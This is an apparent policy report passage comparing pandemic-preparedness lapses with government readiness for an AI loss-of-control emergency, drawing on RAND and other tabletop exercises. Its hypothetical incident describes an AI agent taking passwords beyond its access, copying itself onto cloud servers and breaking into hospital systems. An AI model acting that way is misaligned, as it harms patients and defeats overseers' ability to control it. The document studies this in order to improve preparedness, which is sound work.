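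Officials may also be planning for the kind of emergency they already know. In June 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) organized an AI exercise with companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes it as a four-hour discussion among more than 50 experts. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise* lists aims including better response plans and information sharing for cyber incidents that involve AI. This practice would help against an escaped agent, which would also act through computers. But plans for a hack usually assume there is a person to identify, deter or arrest.

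Policy institutes have rehearsed loss of control more directly. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*, participants received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI developer and later saw signs of foreign interference.

It is too early to say whether attention to AI will fade as attention to disease did, and the influence of voters is unclear. But AI, like pandemic preparedness before COVID-19, has no lead agency with money and authority, and this was the only cause that contributed to all five of the pandemic failures compared earlier. It is therefore reasonable to expect some under-preparation, though how much depends on the differences between the two dangers.

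### No past disasters to count

Four influenza pandemics began in about a century, which let planners make at least a rough forecast. No AI system has ever caused a disaster by escaping human control, so anyone who asks for money to prepare for AI emergencies has no comparable frequency to cite. Officials neglected pandemics even when they could cite one, so in this respect the pandemic record is too optimistic a guide to AI preparedness.

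Some critics go further and say that governments should not base policy on such a speculative danger. The most careful version of this view is AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They write about human extinction, the most extreme form of loss of control. A government that imposes costs on people, they argue, owes them a justification, and there are only three ways to justify a probability:

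- **Past cases.** Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from accidents among similar drivers. Nothing in the past is similar enough to extinction caused by AI.
- **Theory.** Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and understand how frequency changes with size, so they can estimate the chance of an impact larger than any they have seen. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI.
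- **Judgment.** In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent. The median for forecasters with strong records was 0.38 percent. They had spent months trying to persuade each other.

Track records cannot settle who is right about rare dangers. The essay describes a hypothetical forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and a second who is equally good but never gives a probability below 1 percent. Under one standard scoring method, the first would need to make about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95 percent chance of scoring higher than the second. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate rare dangers for a whole career without anyone being able to prove it from the forecasts.

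Narayanan and Kapoor direct this argument at costly policies, such as restricting the release of AI models that anyone can download. A critic could extend it to emergency planning. People can imagine any number of unprecedented disasters, and a government that planned for all of them would waste money and lose public trust. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) is vulnerable to this objection because it argues that a threat need only be plausible to deserve preparation, and a great many threats are plausible.

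The best reply is that planning costs little compared with the damage it could avert. Suppose that a small planning team and a yearly exercise cost $10 million, that a serious loss of control would cost $100 billion, and that planning would avert 1 percent of that damage, or $1 billion. The plan pays for itself if the yearly chance of such an event is above 1 percent. If the damage were $1 trillion, the threshold would fall to 0.1 percent. An official still has to judge whether the risk exceeds the threshold, but that is easier than choosing an exact figure. Much of the plan would also help against criminals who use AI, so its value does not depend on loss of control alone.

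Another reply is to stop expressing the danger as a single probability. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. One side of the six is known to have a star, which Lohn calls a "belief" of 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so the "plausibility" is 4/6. The gap between the two numbers measures ignorance. A policymaker should want to know whether an expert who gives a 25 percent chance of an AI catastrophe has strong evidence on both sides or almost no evidence.

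This would make arguments about AI risk clearer, but it would not show a government what to buy. When almost nothing is known, almost anything has a high plausibility, including the alien landing that Narayanan and Kapoor use as their example of an empty forecast. Officials would still have to compare costs and favor measures that work against several dangers. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* argues more modestly that security leaders should be ready to adapt their plans whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about AI.

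The objection that AI risk is speculative is therefore a good reason to reject expensive measures based only on an estimate of the probability of extinction, but a weak reason to have no emergency plan. The pandemic record also suggests that a better estimate would help less than one might hope, since British ministers had one for pandemics and still did little.

### A danger that benefits its host

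A country with a leading AI company gains tax revenue, scientific progress and military power from the same technology that might escape control, whereas no government profits from a new virus. The people who would have to restrict AI therefore also have reasons to protect it. This is another way in which the pandemic record gives too optimistic a picture of AI risk.

RAND Europe tested this conflict with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three sessions in which 15 to 20 officials played a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks, and the government had publicly funded the model's developer. To act against the company, ministers would have had to admit a failure and damage a national asset. The exercise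 was about misuse, but ministers would face the same conflict if the model had acted on its own.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), Brian Jackson of RAND argues that governments have a self-interested reason to be careful, because countries compete over what remains of AI's benefits after the cost of accidents. Suppose one country gains $1 trillion a year from AI and loses $400 billion to accidents, while a slower, more careful country gains $800 billion and loses $100 billion. The careful country is $100 billion a year ahead.

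Jackson's argument is sound for countries but weaker for the people who lead them. A president can claim credit for a new data center within one term, while the benefit of preventing an accident is invisible. The masks had the same problem. The argument is more likely to persuade companies that would pay for their own accidents.

### Leaders who are already paying attention

Pandemic specialists struggled to get senior officials to listen. Presidents and prime ministers discuss AI regularly, so a warning about it is more likely to reach them than pandemic warnings were. But they may respond worse than leaders did to pandemic warnings, because much of their attention to AI is on competition.

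RAND found signs of this in four runs of a simulated meeting of the president's top security advisers, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). The players first faced a huge cyberattack on robots, vehicles, and power and water systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and they did not know who was responsible. A week later in the story, they learned that AI agents acting on their own had caused it and were spreading worldwide.

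The players' preferred responses depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for example near Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. They could hardly do both, so leaders who think about AI mainly as a contest with China could waste the first days of an emergency on the wrong response, or make the right one impossible.

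The players found some measures that made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating suspect data centers and strengthening the defenses of essential services. Governments can prepare these without knowing what kind of attack to expect.

### Evidence inside companies

The first news of COVID-19 came from a public service that doctors and health officials used, and Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence within two weeks. An AI developer keeps most of the equivalent evidence in its own records. According to Wasil and colleagues, Biden's 2023 order required companies to report safety test results, but not dangerous abilities their staff noticed in other ways. The European officials in RAND's exercises also had to rely on the developer's account of its model.

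Governments are less able to detect a loss of control over AI now than the pandemic record suggests, but they could do more to improve detection. In January 2020 the United States could not make China admit a CDC team, but it can pass a law requiring American companies to open their records. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so inspectors would not have to watch a whole country.

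This advantage is smaller for models that anyone can download. In the second half of the European exercises, a rival released such a model with few safeguards, and the ministers lost most of their leverage. Gradual change could also make the evidence hard to interpret. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* expects control to be lost gradually in most cases, in which case the emergency may have no clear start.

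### Prevention at the source

Governments cannot stop viruses from evolving in animals, but the people who build AI systems can decide what those systems are able to access. Stix and colleagues recommend least privilege, an old computer security rule that a system should have only the permissions it needs for its task. An agent that summarizes medical statistics, for example, does not need to be able to log in to other organizations' websites. Good prevention could make an AI emergency much less likely, which is the best reason to think the pandemic record is too gloomy a guide to AI.

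Prevention has limits, however. Jackson cites the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Careful developers also cannot control careless ones. And if someone steals a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, nobody can take back every copy.

Confidence in prevention could also discourage planning for its failure. British officials made the opposite mistake when they assumed that they could not stop influenza and so planned mainly for deaths. In AI, by contrast, Ross Gruetzemacher of the Transformative Futures Institute notes that researchers have done extensive work on preventing loss of control and very little on what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control (Gruetzemacher, 2026).

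### A hypothetical incident

The Crimson Contagion exercise raised five questions that apply to almost any national emergency. Suppose an American company uses an AI agent to repair its own software. Over a weekend, the agent obtains passwords it should not have and starts copies of itself on servers rented from two cloud companies, one of which has a data center in Germany. The copies look for more computing power. On Monday they break into the scheduling systems of 40 hospitals in three states, and surgeons cancel operations. Nobody outside the company knows an AI is responsible, and the company itself is not yet sure.

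The right-hand column of the table gives judgments about how existing American arrangements would probably work.

| Question | Crimson Contagion, 2019 | The AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads? | HHS, though participants disagreed about what it was leading | Unclear, because several agencies would each have part of the job |
| Who can assign tasks to other departments? | HHS could not | Probably only the White House |
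| Who pays? | HHS needed $10 billion from Congress | Hospitals and cloud companies at first, and perhaps the developer later |
| Who reports to whom? | HHS and FEMA sent the NSC separate briefings | Each victim tells its usual agency, and the developer has the best information |
| What is in short supply? | Vaccines, masks and syringes | People who understand the model, secure communications and clean backup systems |

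On Monday the incident would look like a crime. A 2016 presidential directive on cyber incidents gave the FBI the lead in pursuing whoever is responsible and the Department of Homeland Security the lead in helping victims. HHS would be involved because the victims are hospitals. This arrangement could work for a day or two. Once officials learned that nobody was directing the software, the Commerce Department's AI testing center would have the most relevant knowledge, but it exists to evaluate models, not to run emergencies.

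The developer could switch off the agent on its own servers but could not order the cloud companies to do so on theirs. Export controls, which the Commerce Department used against two models in June 2026, are less useful against copies already running on other people's machines. In Germany, American officials could only ask for help. The RAND players also thought the government had a poor ability to shut down compromised systems and would need help from the companies that make and run them.

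Agencies might also give contradictory instructions. In the 2019 exercise, HHS found that its own divisions had sometimes given health care companies inconsistent or inaccurate guidance. In the AI case, the FBI might reasonably tell a cloud company to preserve the copies as evidence while CISA, also reasonably, told it to delete them. The RAND players wanted both to stop the agents and to capture a version for study, so someone would need to decide in advance which to do first.

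Funding might be an easier problem than in a pandemic, because the emergency would begin in a few organizations and there would be a company to sue. But lawsuits take years and hospitals have weekly bills, so the government might still have to pay first and recover the cost later. Until the president decided, lawyers would probably disagree about whether disaster funds were available, as they did in March 2020.

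The shortage of people would be harder to fix during the emergency. Many of the RAND players noted that AI expertise is concentrated in private companies. The engineers who know most about the agent would work for the company that lost control of it, and they might face pressure to play down the damage. A government could sign agreements beforehand with experts at rival companies and universities, and these agreements would cost far less than a stockpile of masks.

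Closing most of the other gaps also requires an order, an agreement or a law more than it requires money. The same was true of many gaps that the Crimson Contagion exercise exposed, and officials did not close them.

### Proposals for AI emergencies

Wasil and colleagues divide emergency preparedness into three tasks: detecting a threat, getting the news to senior officials, and responding. They test the US government's preparedness with a scenario in which an AI system speeds up its developer's research tenfold. The company's safety staff ask for a pause, but its leaders refuse because they fear that a less careful rival will overtake them. Worried employees do not know whom to call. If one reached a junior official, that official might not know whom to tell, and a senior official might not see why faster AI research was a security problem.

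Wasil and colleagues propose that the government spend the first 48 hours halting work on the system, securing its weights, and bringing together AI and security experts. Their later steps, which include nationalizing AI development, are openly speculative. The ten recommendations that follow are more practical and do not depend on the details of the scenario.

RAND's proposals come from the simulated meetings and a separate study of emergency planning. The meetings are useful evidence of what officials would want, but not of what would work. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and most of the rest were analysts. They talked for two hours and did not operate any real system.

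The table compares each main proposal with the pandemic lapse it most resembles. The last column is a judgment based on what survived in the pandemic record.

| Proposal | Recommended by | Pandemic lapse | Would it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government inspectors inside AI companies | Wasil and colleagues | The CDC had cut its staff in China | Doubtful, because such posts are easy to cut in quiet years |
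| Hotline staffed by AI security experts | Wasil and colleagues | States' requests for supplies went unanswered in 2019 | The number would, but the expert staff might not |
| Emergency office | Wasil and colleagues, Georgetown Security Studies Review | The 2018 merger ended the separate biodefense directorate | Probably not without a president who wants it |
| Written plans | Wasil and colleagues, Smith and colleagues | The 2016 playbook went unused | The document would, but officials might ignore it |
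| Agreed thresholds for an emergency | Somani and colleagues, Shamir and colleagues | The 2019 threat assessment named no warning signs | Likely, if a law or standing order contains them |
| Regular drills | Wasil and colleagues | Exercises kept finding the same problems | The drills would, but the repairs might not follow |
| Backups for essential services | Smith and colleagues | Officials did not replace the masks used in 2009 | Fairly likely, because they also protect against hackers |
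| Direct channel to China | Smith and colleagues | China withheld information in January 2020 | Only while relations allow it |
| Better security for model weights | Wasil and colleagues, Somani and colleagues | No close equivalent | Likely, because developers also want to protect their property |

The emergency office, modeled on the White House pandemic office (OPPR), is the proposal that borrows most directly from pandemic policy. Georgetown Security Studies Review recommends copying five of OPPR's features: a broad view of threats, a duty to clarify which agency does what, work with other countries, drills, and direct access to the president. These are the right functions. A former official told NOTUS that agencies sometimes cannot coordinate on their own and "somebody needs to break the tie".

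But the article describes American authorities as having already "honed strategies" for a rapid response to pandemics, which is hard to reconcile with their response in 2020. OPPR also lost its staff within about two years of opening, although a law required the office to exist. Before it closed, its staff passed their outbreak playbook to the National Security Council, and former officials told NOTUS they were unsure how the administration was using it. An AI office built on the same model would have the same weakness. It might do better at first, because presidents care more about AI than about disease, but a president who cared mainly about competition could redirect the office to that goal.

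The pandemic preparations that lasted longer either needed almost no upkeep, like South Korea's power to approve tests quickly, or had steady funding, like anthrax vaccine and mRNA research.

The nearest AI equivalent of the South Korean law would be a standing emergency power to demand a developer's records and to order cloud companies to shut down particular copies of a system. Several of the proposals would need this power, but none makes it central. A government could misuse it against a company it disliked, so the law should require a judge's approval for each order or make orders expire after a few days unless a judge renews them. The government would also still need some permanent expert staff, because the power would be of little use to officials who didn't know what to ask for.

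Stronger backups and better security for model weights have the kind of commercial support that kept mRNA research going. They also protect against thieves and hostile states, which governments already spend money to stop. Measures that matter only if an AI acts on its own, such as procedures for finding and shutting down its copies, have the least natural support and are the most likely to be neglected, as mask stockpiles were.

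Exercises are the cheapest place to begin, as long as they test more than discussion. RAND plans to run its scenario again with ready-made playbooks for players to criticize. An AI exercise modeled on Crimson Contagion would have a developer report a simulated escape on a weekend, through the channel it would use for a real one, and measure the time until someone with the authority to act called a cloud company.
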